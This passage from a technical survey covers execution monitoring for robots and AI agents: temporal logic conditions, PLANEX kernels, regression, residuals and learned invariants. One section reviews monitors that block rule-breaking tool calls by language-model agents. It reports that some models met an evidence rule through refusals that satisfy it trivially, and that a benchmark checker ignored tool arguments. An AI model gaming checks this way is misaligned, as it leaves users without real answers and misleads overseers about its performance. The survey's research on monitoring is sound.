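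$$\Box\,\Diamond_{[0,\tau]}\,(\mathit{speed} \le T)$$

raises one only if every reading over a period of length $\tau$ is above the limit. This removes many false alarms but allows a drone to speed almost all the time, as long as one reading in each period is low enough. A stricter version requires that, after any reading above the limit, the drone soon begins a period of some minimum length within it.

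All three formulas express "do not exceed the speed limit", but they permit quite different flights. This somewhat weakens the claim that anybody can review a written condition. An inspector can easily read $\Box\,\Diamond_{[0,\tau]}$ as a speed limit with a small tolerance and not notice that it allows a drone to speed for most of the flight.

### How the Linköping group tested the framework

Most of the measurements concern computing time. The helicopter's computer had a 1.4 GHz processor, which it also needed for planning, and received a new state every 100 ms. The group tested it with many copies of one condition, which required that a statement never stay false for more than a second, and with sequences of readings designed to make the rewriting as slow as possible. The computer could keep up with about 2,500 copies, and ten copies took at most 0.4% of its time. The deliveries never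 needed more than a few dozen conditions at once and usually needed far fewer.

A condition of this form with a limit of one hour takes as little computation to check as one with a limit of one second, because progression only changes the number in the formula. According to the group, the demanding part is obtaining and processing the sensor data, which any monitor has to do.

The group mainly used the simulator to test whether the conditions detect failures. They made simulated drones drop boxes or fail to take off, and other failures happened by accident. For example, when a drone switched off its magnet above the delivery point, the box fell and sometimes bounced or rolled away. The group considers the simulator about as good as the real helicopter for testing a wide variety of failures.

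On the real helicopter, the group could test only conditions about flight, and the helicopter flew so reliably that the monitor had few failures to detect. The group does not report how many failures the conditions caught or missed, or how many false alarms they caused. The experiments are good evidence that a small computer can handle checking formulas, but they give no estimate of how many failed deliveries a hand-written list would detect.

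### Formulas that no finite run can decide

Logicians designed linear temporal logic (LTL), the most common temporal logic, for runs that never end. A monitor observes only a finite part of a run, which may not be enough to determine whether a formula is true, as with the climbing condition that has no deadline.

Research on runtime verification, which tests a running system's sequence of events against a formal specification, deals with this by adding a third verdict. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define the verdict on a formula $\varphi$ after a finite run $u$ as follows:

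- false, if no continuation of $u$ satisfies $\varphi$;
- true, if every continuation of $u$ satisfies $\varphi$;
- inconclusive, in all other cases.

Suppose the drone must not release its box until it is above the drop-off point. The verdict becomes permanently false if the drone releases the box early, and permanently true if it reaches the drop-off point with the box. Until then, the verdict is inconclusive. Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would be misleading here, because it would have to report a flight that could still go wrong as either a success or a failure. Their monitors also give the final verdict as early as the definition allows.

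For some formulas, a monitor can never reach a final verdict. One example is $\Box\,\Diamond\,\mathit{charging}$, which requires that the drone always eventually return to its charger. Whatever the drone does, the monitor reports "inconclusive" forever. It cannot report "false", because a drone that has been away for a week may still come back, or "true", because a drone that has returned a hundred times may never return again.

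A formula is monitorable if, from every point in a run, some continuation would lead to a final verdict. Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2021) report in *From LTL to rLTL monitoring* that 44% of the formulas in Bauer and colleagues' experiments were not monitorable.

This percentage describes one collection of formulas and doesn't mean that almost half of a robot's conditions are useless. Adding a time limit, as Peters and Parnas recommended, usually solves the problem. If the drone must return to its charger at least every six hours, the monitor can raise an alarm as soon as six hours pass without a visit.

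Mascle and colleagues try a different solution, which keeps the formula and adds more truth values. In robust LTL, a formula can be violated to different degrees. For the requirement that a drone must always be stable, the values are:

| Value | What the drone does |
|---|---|
| 1111 | It is always stable |
| 0111 | It is unstable at times, but from some moment on it is always stable |
| 0011 | It keeps switching between stable and unstable for ever |
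| 0001 | It is stable at some point, but from some moment on it is always unstable |
| 0000 | It is never stable |

During a flight, the monitor evaluates each digit separately and writes "?" for any digit it cannot yet decide. Suppose bad weather makes the drone unstable during take-off. An ordinary LTL monitor reports a violation, and its verdict stays the same for the rest of the flight. The robust monitor first reports 0???, since perfect stability is no longer possible. When the drone steadies, the monitor changes this to 0??1, since the worst outcome is no longer possible either.

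Robust LTL also handles conditional requirements better than ordinary LTL. For example, a drone might be required to stay on course at all times if the wind always stays below a limit. In ordinary LTL, one gust above the limit makes the condition false, so the drone can go anywhere without violating the requirement. In robust LTL, a mild violation of the wind condition permits only an equally mild violation of the course condition.

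Mascle and colleagues found that every formula from Bauer and colleagues' experiments is monitorable under these semantics. This only partly solves the problem, because a formula can count as monitorable even if the monitor decides just one digit of the verdict. For the charging requirement, the robust monitor reports ???1 after the drone first visits the charger. This rules out the worst outcome, in which the drone never charges, but whether it will keep returning is as uncertain as before. An operator who needs an alarm when the drone fails to come back still has to specify a deadline.

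### From aviation documents to flight tests

Schirmer's thesis, defended in February 2026, applies written conditions to real aircraft. At the German Aerospace Center, he studied how to turn aviation regulations and standards into conditions that a monitor can test. These documents are a useful starting point because experts and authorities have already agreed on them, so the engineer does not have to decide alone what safe flight requires. An inspector can also trace each condition back to the rule behind it.

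Long tasks need long formulas, which are hard to write and read. Schirmer's temporal behaviour trees address this by combining temporal formulas with behaviour trees, a common way to program robots by breaking a task into smaller ones. A delivery might consist of a pickup, a flight and a release, and the pickup might consist of hovering, lowering the magnet and attaching the box. An engineer can then write a short condition for each part of the task. If the robot already uses behaviour trees, the engineer can build on them to add monitoring.

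The tree also helps after a flight. One of Schirmer's algorithms divides a recorded flight into segments and matches each segment to a part of the specification, so developers can see which part of the task went wrong. Another finds the smallest change to the recording that would make it satisfy the specification. For example, if a drone missed a landing, this could show how far its path was from an acceptable one. He tried these methods on several cases, including a drone landing autonomously on a ship.

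For monitoring during flight, Schirmer built tools that connect the generated monitors to a drone's software. Some of his monitors check whether the drone stays inside a permitted area or close to its planned path, and another cross-checks the output of a machine-learning component. He reports that the monitors were effective for both purposes in flight tests.

These tests go further than those at Linköping, where the monitor had little to detect on the real helicopter. But their requirements are unusually well suited to written conditions. The permitted area has an exact boundary, and position sensors measure almost directly whether the drone has crossed it. Schirmer contrasts a cargo drone, whose failures can kill people, with a robot that tidies a room and might be allowed to break something now and then. The tidying robot's conditions would be harder to write, although mistakes in them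 would do less harm.

### Rules for software agents

Engineers have recently begun to apply temporal rules to software agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system. Each tool call is a distinct event with a name and arguments that the software can record exactly, so a monitor avoids much of the trouble with noisy sensors. The monitor can also check a call before the agent makes it, whereas the drone's monitor can detect a dropped box only after it falls.

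*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for such rules. For example, $\Box\,(\mathit{search} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathit{cite})$ means that the agent must eventually follow every search with a citation. Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the record so far and checks whether the result definitely breaks a rule. It checks rules that contain "eventually" when the run ends, since the agent could still satisfy them until then. These rules have a definite answer at that point because an agent's run ends at a known moment, unlike the infinite runs of LTL.

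Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and score a run by the share of the total weight held by the rules the agent followed. They tested seven language models on 12 kinds of procedure, such as repeating a step for every item in a list. Each model did 360 runs in each of three settings. In the baseline setting, the monitor only scored the run afterwards. Under "block-and-warn", if a call broke a rule, the monitor blocked it and sent a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. Under "soft-block", the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

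| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised the scores of five models, most of all DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and lowered the scores of the two models that had started with the highest. Ending the run lowered three models' scores below their baselines, probably because it left them no chance to correct their mistakes.

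These results are about enforcing rules that are already correct. The tools did simple arithmetic, and the researchers generated the rules from a reference solution for each task. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that in a real company, experts would have to write the rules. The study does not measure how difficult that is or how many mistakes the experts would make.

Another of their experiments shows how a reasonable rule can reward the wrong behaviour. Agents answered questions about the code of 16 Python projects. To catch agents that answer from memory, the rule required every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in the output of some tool. When the researchers instructed the models more strictly to use only retrieved evidence, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that followed the rule and were correct rose from 0% to 3.4%, while the share that followed it and were incorrect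 rose from 1.6% to 9.7%. For the larger models, most of the additional rule-following answers were refusals, which satisfy the rule automatically because they contain no names or numbers.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, start from manuals that companies have written for their employees. In their main example, an agent books business trips. It must check the distance before it books anything, it must not book a flight for a distance under 500 km, and it may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is left. Language models draft the formulas from the manual. The ban on short flights becomes

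$$\Box\,\bigl(\mathit{short\_distance} \rightarrow \Box\,\lnot\,\mathit{book\_flight}\bigr),$$

which the monitor tracks separately for each route, so that a short trip to Montreal does not prevent a flight to Chicago.

MENTOR treats the agent's task as a game against its surroundings, in which the agent chooses calls and the surroundings determine the results. It blocks any call after which the agent could no longer be sure of finishing the task within the rules, even if the call breaks no rule immediately. It also recommends a next step, such as checking the distance. MENTOR also blocks the agent from stopping before it has made the booking, which makes "the agent must eventually book the trip" a condition that the monitor can enforce.

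Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five of its attempts. On a set of banking tasks, Llama 3.1 improved from 0% to 76%. On a set of airline tasks, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 34% to 61%. The benefit was sometimes much smaller. On retail tasks, Haiku 4.5 went from 23% to 26%, a change well within the margin of error.

Part of the improvement comes from the advice, so these figures overstate what detecting violations achieves alone. AgentSpec provides a partial comparison because it blocks calls without recommending alternatives. On one set of tasks, Gemma 4 succeeded 51% of the time without a monitor, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. Each figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so this comparison cannot establish how much the advice adds.

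The formulas in MENTOR are exact, but some of their terms are not. The rule about business class depends on whether the traveller has an urgent reason. A second language model, the labeler, determines this from the traveller's request, which is in ordinary English. It also classifies tool results written in plain language, for example by whether they report a distance under 500 km.

The distance only has to be read correctly, but whether a message is urgent depends on what the company wants, which the manual may never have specified. Suppose an employee writes that an important client is unhappy and would like to meet on Thursday. One manager would call this urgent and another would not. The labeler has to assign one label, and the monitor then applies the formula perfectly to that label. Part of the specification has moved from the readable rule into a trained model, where nobody can review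 it.

Some of this is avoidable. A company could define "urgent" as a trip that starts within 48 hours, and ordinary software could check that. Better labelers also make fewer reading errors. Anand and colleagues found that untrained open-weight models performed poorly at labeling, while the small proprietary model GPT-4.1 mini was satisfactory and a small open model could match it after training. They still list the labeler as a limitation of MENTOR because it makes the monitor's behaviour less predictable.

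### The conditions nobody wrote

The main objection to this approach is that a monitor checks only the conditions someone has written. Anand and colleagues found an example in SOP-Bench, a published set of tests for agents. Its automatic checker looked at which tools an agent called but ignored the arguments, so it accepted some runs where the agent called the right tool with the wrong values. The people who wrote the checker designed it specifically to judge whether agents follow procedures, yet they left out a condition that seems obvious in hindsight.

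The usual reply is that a partial specification still catches the failures it covers. The box condition, for example, catches a dropped box whatever the cause. One correct formula may be very useful if the failure it covers is both likely and serious, and the tests at Linköping suggest that checking it takes almost no computation. The list of conditions can also grow. Once the Linköping group noticed that its first box condition ignored a box dropped at 5 m, it could write a better one.

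Engineers can also choose conditions that cover many causes at once. Doherty and colleagues describe a navigation system by Fernández and Simmons that arranges its monitors in a hierarchy. A general monitor at the top might raise an alarm when an action takes too long, whatever the cause, even one that nobody foresaw. Monitors lower down detect particular symptoms. The general alarm provides little information about what went wrong, and it comes late, since a robot that gets stuck in the first second triggers no alarm until the time limit.

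Even this covers only failures whose effects somebody thought to measure. If the drone delivers medicine on time but the medicine has become too warm on the way, every condition about the flight, the magnet and the deadline will hold. An engineer could add a temperature sensor and a one-line formula, but first somebody has to realise that the temperature matters.

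## Deriving the conditions from the plan or a model

A planner works out which facts each action and the goal require, so an engineer who writes monitoring conditions by hand repeats some of this work. A program can instead extract these facts from the planner's calculations and use them as monitoring conditions. Engineers then do not have to write conditions for each new plan, and the program will not miss a condition that the model implies.

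### PLANEX and the fetch-a-box plan

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built a monitor of this kind in the early 1970s for a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. A program called STRIPS made the plans, and another called PLANEX carried them out. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains the method using the example of a robot that has to fetch a box from the next room.

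The robot is in room R1 and the box is in room R2. Door D1 connects these two rooms, and another door leads from R2 to a third room, R3. STRIPS finds a plan with two actions:

1. Go through D1 from R1 to R2.
2. Push the box through D1 from R2 to R1.

PLANEX stores the plan in a triangle table. Each row lists the facts that one action requires, and the last row lists the facts that the goal requires. The columns show where each fact comes from. Without the facts that nothing in the plan requires, the table looks like this:

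| Row | True from the start | Added by action 1 | Added by action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: required by action 1 | Robot in R1; D1 connects R1 and R2 | | |
| 2: required by action 2 | Box in R2; D1 connects R1 and R2 | Robot in R2 | |
| 3: required by the goal | The object is a box | | Box in R1 |

PLANEX tests conditions called kernels. A kernel contains everything that the rest of the plan requires but does not itself supply. Kernel 2, for example, consists of rows 2 and 3 without the last column. It requires the robot and the box to be in R2, D1 to connect the rooms, and the object to be a box. It leaves out "box in R1" because action 2 has not yet produced that fact. If kernel 2 is true and the actions work as modelled, the robot can start from action 2 and reach the goal.

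Before each action, PLANEX tests the kernels in reverse order and stops when it finds one that is true. If that is kernel 3, the task is complete. If it is kernel 1 or 2, the robot carries out the action with that number. If no kernel is true, PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

| Situation | Highest true kernel | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is in R1 and the box in R2, as at the start | 1 | Go through the door |
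| The robot has reached R2 | 2 | Push the box |
| The box is in R1 | 3 | Stop |
| The robot tried to reach R2 but is still in R1 | 1 | Try the door again |
| The robot lost the box during the push and returned to R1 alone | 1 | Go back for the box |
| Somebody has carried the box to R1 | 3 | Stop |
| Somebody has carried the box to R3 | None | Make a new plan |

The first three rows are the plan going well. The other four are surprises, and nobody wrote a rule for any of them.

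PLANEX also replaces specific rooms and doors with variables where the plan allows it. Suppose the robot takes the wrong door and ends up in R3. All the kernels above are then false, because kernel 1 requires the robot to be in R1, kernel 2 requires it to be in R2, and kernel 3 requires the box to be in R1. The generalized kernel 1 requires only that the robot be in some room with a door to the box's room, so the robot can enter R2 from R3 and continue without a new plan.

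*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) works through a longer scenario. The robot has to push three boxes together, but its model of the rooms contains three mistakes. The first box is already next to the second, the model omits another box that is in the way, and a door listed as open is closed. The robot bumps into the unknown box, photographs it and adds it to the model. Kernel 1 is still true, so PLANEX repeats the action with a route around the obstacle. When the robot doesn't find the first box where expected, it takes another picture and corrects the model. PLANEX then skips the push that would have joined the first two boxes.

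No kernel is true at the closed door, so STRIPS searches for a way to make any one of them true. It finds a detour through another room that leads back to the last step of the original plan. This takes less computation than planning the whole task again.

PLANEX tests its kernels against the model, so the scenario works only because the robot's action routines notice each mistake and correct the model.

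### How much of the prediction to check

The kernels are one of several possible answers to the question of which predictions a monitor should check. Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019), in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, distinguish six kinds of expectation, five of which concern the outside world:

- Immediate expectations are the effects of the last action and the preconditions of the next.
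- State expectations are the entire state that the model predicts.
- Informed expectations are the accumulated effects of all actions so far, without those that later actions have undone.
- Regression expectations are the facts on which the rest of the plan and its goal depend. PLANEX's kernels belong to this kind.
- Goldilocks expectations are for cases where the plan is known but its goal is not. They treat everything that the plan achieves as if it were part of the goal.

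Suppose a robot has to switch on two beacons. Its plan is to open a gate, go through it, switch on beacon A, walk to a hill, walk to a river, cross a bridge and switch on beacon B. The robot has just reached the hill. The table shows which kinds of expectation would raise an alarm at this point.

| What has changed | Immediate | State | Informed | Regression | Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
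| Somebody has switched beacon A off | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The gate has closed behind the robot | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The bridge has collapsed | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| There is mud far from the route | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Immediate expectations are too narrow because the robot would complete every remaining action and report success even though beacon A was off. State expectations are too broad because they would raise an alarm about the mud, which makes no difference. Only regression expectations raise an alarm for the beacon and the bridge but not for the gate or the mud. According to Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, they also require the least sensing of the four kinds of expectations that can guarantee the goal.

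Working back from the goal requires the system to know both the goal and the complete plan. Some planners start from a task, such as "patrol the harbour", and break it into smaller tasks without stating which facts should be true at the end. A monitor then has no goal to work back from. For a robot that plans only a few steps ahead, informed expectations may be the best available, since they depend only on what the robot has already done.

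### Working backwards from the goal

Regression calculates the required facts by starting from the goal and going through the plan in reverse. For a plan with $n$ actions, let $R_i$ be the set of facts that must be true before action $a_i$, and let $G$ be the goal. Then

$$R_{n+1} = G, \qquad R_i = \mathit{pre}(a_i) \cup \bigl(R_{i+1} \setminus \mathit{add}(a_i)\bigr),$$

where $\mathit{pre}(a_i)$ contains the action's preconditions and $\mathit{add}(a_i)$ the facts it makes true. The formula assumes that $a_i$ does not destroy any fact in $R_{i+1}$, which is true of every valid plan.

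In the fetch-a-box plan, $R_3$ contains "box in R1". The push makes this true, so the calculation replaces it with the push's preconditions, which are that the robot and the box are in R2 and that D1 connects the rooms. One more step replaces "robot in R2" with "robot in R1". The resulting three sets of conditions match the three kernels, except for the fact that the object is a box.

Fritz and McIlraith showed in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (2007) that PLANEX and several later systems had all been doing regression without calling it that. The older systems obtained their conditions as a by-product of how they planned. When regression is done separately from planning, it works with any planner whose action language allows it, including faster planners that search forwards from the initial state. Fritz and McIlraith also proved that their version of the algorithm continues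 a plan exactly when the model implies that the rest of the plan will still reach the goal.

They then extended the method to plans that still work but may no longer be the best. In one of their examples, an agent drives to a market, buys goods and takes them to a depot. Suppose, with invented prices, that driving costs 10 for market 1 and 16 for market 2, and that each item costs 5 at market 1 and 3 at market 2. Two items cost 20 in total using market 1 and 22 using market 2, so the agent sets off for market 1. If the order then grows to four items, the totals become 30 and 28, and the agent should reconsider. The monitor stores the cost formula for each alternative and recalculates only those containing a value that has changed.

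Fritz and McIlraith tested this on nine shopping problems. They changed one fact at a time, for instance by multiplying a price by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and compared their monitor with replanning from scratch. Over 2,574 cases, the monitor was on average 209 times as fast, and it was slower in only eight. In 545 cases, the change affected nothing relevant, so the monitor recalculated nothing.

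| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The plan is still the best | 1,785 |
| The plan no longer works | 105 |
| There may be a better plan | 684 |

In 340 of the 684 doubtful cases, the new search showed that the old plan was still the best. The monitor therefore triggered replanning unnecessarily in 340 of 789 cases, or 43%. Fritz and McIlraith accept this because avoiding these false alarms would itself require further planning. If finding a new plan takes a fraction of a second, the false alarms waste little time, and the monitor still avoids most of the replanning.

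These experiments measure speed, not how well the monitor detects failures. They changed only facts that the model already contained, and they gave the program the new state directly.

### Programs with choices

A planner often outputs a fixed sequence of actions, but a programmer may prefer to give the robot a program with loops and open choices. Regression through every possible path of such a program can get complicated. The monitor can instead use the test from Fritz's survey and simulate the rest of the program after an unexpected event.

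De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski take this approach in *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs*. They define execution monitoring as observing the world for discrepancies between "physical reality" and the robot's "mental reality", and recovering from them. Fritz also includes recovery in the definition, but Agia does not.

Let $\delta$ be the part of the program that remains, ending with a test of whether the goal is true. Let $s'$ be the situation after the unexpected event, and let $\mathit{Do}(\delta, s', s'')$ mean that $\delta$ can run from $s'$ and finish in $s''$. The event is relevant if no such ending exists:

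$$\mathit{Relevant}(\delta, s') \;\equiv\; \lnot \exists s''.\ \mathit{Do}(\delta, s', s'')$$

If the event is relevant, the monitor looks for the shortest sequence of actions $p$ after which the program can finish, and inserts $p$ before $\delta$. It tries all sequences of one action first, then all sequences of two, and so on.

Their demonstration uses a simulated robot that stacks lettered blocks to spell "rome" or "paris", while a user interferes by typing moves. There is no "p" block, so the robot starts on "rome". The user first covers several blocks, including one of the three "o" blocks. Enough blocks remain free, so the monitor does nothing. The user then covers the other two "o" blocks, one with an "i" and one with an "r". The program can no longer finish, so the monitor inserts one action, which moves the "r" to the table. Later, the user piles three blocks on the "o" that the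 robot is about to use, and the monitor inserts three actions to remove them.

De Giacomo and colleagues introduce recovery as a plan that restores the state the world would have been in without the interference. Their implemented monitor usefully does less. After the second disturbance, it leaves the "i" block where the user put it, because the robot needs only one free "o".

The method has two weaknesses. It ignores helpful events, so if the user completes the tower, the robot may still move blocks to finish a program whose goal has already been met, whereas PLANEX would stop. The search for a recovery also grows quickly as the recovery gets longer. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 1,000 sequences of three actions and a million sequences of six.

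### Residuals

For quantities such as fuel and altitude, a monitor can use the control engineers' method of comparing each reading with a calculated value. They call the difference the residual. If $y(t)$ is the measured value at time $t$ and $\hat{y}(t)$ is the value that the model predicts, then

$$r(t) = y(t) - \hat{y}(t),$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $|r(t)| > \delta$.

Suppose a drone takes off with 10 litres of fuel, give or take 0.2 litres, and its model uses a burn rate of 0.5 litres per kilometre. After 6 km, the model predicts 7.0 litres. If an accurate gauge reads 6.3 litres, the residual is −0.7 litres. Uncertainty about the fuel at take-off can explain only 0.2 litres of that, so the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm does not identify the cause, which could be a leak or a headwind.

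Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call a similar method "bounded expectations". It starts with an interval, such as 9.8 to 10.2 litres, and subtracts the predicted consumption from both ends. After 6 km, the drone should have between 6.8 and 7.2 litres left. Subtracting the same amount from both ends assumes the predicted consumption is exact. If the drone may burn anything from 0.45 to 0.55 litres per kilometre, the interval should widen during the flight, reaching 6.5 to 7.5 litres after 6 km.

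The wider interval prevents false alarms on windy days but can hide a small leak indefinitely. If the drone burns 0.5 litres per kilometre and leaks another 0.04, the residual grows by 0.04 litres per kilometre while the tolerance grows by 0.05, so the reading never leaves the interval. A better model of the wind would narrow the interval and reveal the leak.

A large residual shows that the model's prediction differs from the reading, but either can be wrong. In ispace's lunar landing, the prediction was most likely wrong.

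### What the model leaves out

All these methods can fail when the model leaves out a relevant fact. In the fetch-a-box example, the action of going through a door requires that the door connect the two rooms, but not that it be open. If D1 is shut, the robot stays in R1 and kernel 1 remains true, so PLANEX, following its rule, would keep trying to send the robot through the same door. In Fikes's earlier scenario the monitor is no better, but the model records whether doors are open, so PLANEX requests a detour.

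A gap in the model can also produce a false success. If the robot crushes the box against the door frame, "box in R1" is still true at the end, so PLANEX stops. Regression makes this worse in one respect, because by design it discards every fact that the model gives no reason to check. A monitor that checked the entire predicted state might at least detect the damage.

The objection is weaker when the model omits the cause of a failure but includes its effect. The robot in Fikes's scenario did not know about the box in its way, but it could still tell that it had not reached its destination. The serious gaps are effects that the model omits and obstacles that make an action fail every time.

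Metacognitive expectations, the sixth kind in Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' taxonomy, may help with repeated failures. They concern the system's own reasoning, for example that it will find an explanation whenever it detects a discrepancy. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that stops much sooner than its model predicts because of a mechanical problem. The car detects the difference but cannot explain it, and this second failure suggests that the model is wrong. However, human experts currently have to write these expectations, and deriving conditions was meant to avoid that work. The system must also detect the original discrepancy, so it would still miss a crushed box if its model leaves out that kind of damage.

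### Using background knowledge

Planning models are often sparse on purpose, since every extra fact slows the search. Konečný, Stock and colleagues, in *Planning Domain + Execution Semantics*, point out that more knowledge about execution is often available than the planner uses. They propose putting this extra knowledge in a separate execution model, which the monitor could use to detect failures earlier.

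Bouguerra, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2008) use general knowledge about the world to infer effects that the action model leaves out. Suppose a robot's model specifies only that "enter the kitchen" puts the robot in the kitchen. If the robot has drifted into the office because of an error in its position estimate, its internal map may still place it in the kitchen, and every condition from the plan will appear true. But if the monitor also knows that kitchens usually contain an oven, it can treat the absence of one as evidence that the robot is in the wrong room.

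Bouguerra and colleagues built two versions. One assumes that actions have definite effects and that the sensors are reliable. The other allows for uncertainty in both, and in the state of the world. An example with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose the robot is initially 80% sure that it is in the kitchen. Its camera fails to find an oven in 10% of kitchens and in 98% of other rooms. If it sees no oven, the probability that it is in the kitchen becomes

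$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.98} \approx 0.29.$$

If a robot expects to be in a kitchen but doesn't detect an oven, it should probably look again before deciding that it is lost. A monitor that assumes perfect sensing and an oven in every kitchen would immediately conclude that the robot is in the wrong room.

Bouguerra and colleagues tested both versions in simulation and on real robots. The approach takes less work than writing formulas for each task, because one statement about kitchens applies to every plan that involves entering a kitchen. It also catches failures that nobody linked to a particular action. But somebody still has to supply the statement, and it may be wrong for a particular home. The robot also can't tell that the box is crushed unless the background knowledge includes what an undamaged box looks like.

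### Finding where the model is wrong

A robot can also discover gaps from its own experience. *Plan execution monitoring through detection of unmet expectations about action outcomes* (Mendoza, Veloso and Simmons, 2015) starts from a model that may be inaccurate in some situations. The monitor compares the predicted and actual outcomes of many actions and looks for sets of similar situations in which they differ significantly, such as all passes over a certain distance towards one side of a football pitch. It can then suggest a correction to the model for those situations only.

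They demonstrated the method in robot soccer, where a team may face opponents it knows nothing about. The monitor tracked how well the opponents intercepted passes and searched for situations in which they did better or worse than the model predicted.

Looking at regions matters because an average can hide a local problem. Suppose the model predicts that opponents will intercept 20% of passes, and they intercept 24 out of 100. A result at least this high would occur by chance about one time in five, so it is weak evidence against the model. But suppose 9 of those interceptions came from 15 passes along the left touchline, where the model predicted 3. If the model were right, the chance of 9 or more would be about 1 in 1,300. The team should probably stop passing there, even though its model is accurate elsewhere.

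Searching many regions can create false alarms. If the monitor examined 100 separate regions like this one, there would be about an 8% chance that at least one would look this bad by luck. A monitor that searches many regions therefore needs stronger evidence than one that tests a single region chosen in advance.

The method has also been used outside soccer. *Regions of Inaccurate Modeling for Robot Anomaly Detection and Model Correction* (Mendoza, 2017) reports that service robots used it to detect parts of a building where they were not moving correctly, and to detect that their wheels were starting to fail in turns. A designer could have written a condition for failing wheels, but nobody had to specify in advance that the problem would appear in turns.

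This is the best answer to the objection so far, because it lets the monitor find the model's mistakes. However, Mendoza, Simmons and Veloso note in *Detection and correction of subtle context-dependent robot model inaccuracies using parametric regions* that a subtle inaccuracy may take several observations to distinguish from noise. The method therefore suits robot soccer, where a team can lose a few passes while it learns, better than a lunar landing, which allows only one attempt.

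Like a hand-written condition, the method covers only outcomes that somebody chose to measure. It can reveal an unsuspected problem with passes near the touchline, but if nobody records damage to the pitch, it cannot identify the regions where the robots cause it, however many matches they play.

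## Learning what normal execution looks like

A monitor can raise an alarm about a crushed box only if somebody included damage to the box in the monitor's conditions or model. It may be easier to describe success than to list the ways to fail. Suppose a drone has made a hundred good deliveries and recorded each one. A program can learn from the recordings how the altitude, the load on the cable and the camera images usually change during a flight. The monitor can then raise an alarm when a new flight differs too much from this pattern, even if nobody anticipated the cause. If the camera can see the box, a crushed one will look different from every box in the recordings.

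Some detectors, such as the one in *SAFECAST* (2026), learn from examples of both success and failure. But producing failures on purpose can damage the robot or its surroundings, and no collection of failures will include every kind. Successes are easier to get, since a policy trained by imitation already comes with successful demonstrations.

### Rules inferred from recorded flights

The version of this approach with the most readable output produces ordinary monitoring conditions. A team of software engineers and roboticists tried it on a small drone that had to land on a 50 cm square board, mounted on a wheeled robot that wandered around a room like a robot vacuum cleaner.

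Their program starts from templates, such as "this quantity is never more than $c$". It fills in $c$ from the first recording, then relaxes or discards the rule whenever a later reading contradicts it. If the drone's first landing ends at a height of 0.35 m, the rule is that the final height is at most 0.35 m. If the next successful landing ends at 0.37 m, the limit rises to 0.37 m. Software engineers call a rule that holds in all the recordings an invariant.

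The team added templates for robots. Some limit how often messages arrive or how fast a value changes. Another plots two quantities against each other, such as the drone's tilt and its acceleration, and draws a polygon around all the points from successful runs. A new point outside the polygon violates the rule, even if each quantity is normal by itself.

From 83 successful landings, the program inferred 1,059 rules. When a landing violated one, the drone usually broke it off and tried again. The team tested this under normal conditions and in six situations that the landing system was not designed for. In four of them, these rules revealed the problem:

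| Situation | Rule that the monitor found violated |
|---|---|
| Something already occupied the platform | The drone's final height is at most 0.371 m |
| The platform's position arrived only once every two seconds | The position arrives at least 2.05 times a second |
| Somebody sent false positions for the platform | The platform's speed in one direction is between −0.46 and 1.01 m/s |
| The platform was broken and tilted under the drone | The platform's tilt stays within its usual range |

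Across all seven situations, the failure rate was 76% without the monitor and 11% with it. The test was small, with each version of the system making 20 attempts under normal conditions and five in each other situation. The scoring also favoured caution in two situations, where the platform was occupied or did not exist and the team counted a cancelled landing as a success. A monitor that cancelled every landing would have passed those two but failed the other five, in which the drone had to land. The main drawback was that successful landings took longer, averaging 63 seconds with the monitor and 36 without it, partly because the drone broke off some landings that were not about to fail.

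The team's other drone collected water samples from lakes. The program inferred rules from 16 successful indoor runs over a fish tank, and the team then checked whether a successful flight over a lake followed those rules. They ignored the polygons because many linked unrelated quantities, such as speed and heading, that happened to vary together in the few recordings. The flight violated 24 of the 300 remaining rules. For example, one rule was that the drone's position was reported at least 20 times a second, which was true of the indoor positioning system but not of GPS, which was much slower.

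Because the rules were readable, a person could also notice that one was missing. The drone's main developer expected a rule that the water sensor is wet whenever the pump is on, but the program had not inferred it. When the team searched the recordings for exceptions, they found a bug that sometimes ran the pump dry. The bug had gone unnoticed through hundreds of field missions, although it had probably worn out several pumps. Those missions counted as successes, so a monitor that learned from them would have classified a pump running dry as normal.

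### Turning camera images into a score

Rules of this kind need quantities that are meaningful on their own, such as height or tilt. But a towel-folding policy works from camera images, where a limit on the brightness of one pixel would be useless.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, instead reduce each moment of an attempt to a single number that should be high when the situation is unfamiliar. Their detector, FAIL-Detect, comes mainly from the Toyota Research Institute. They compared several ways of calculating the number, and the most consistent was a new one called logpZO. It works as follows:

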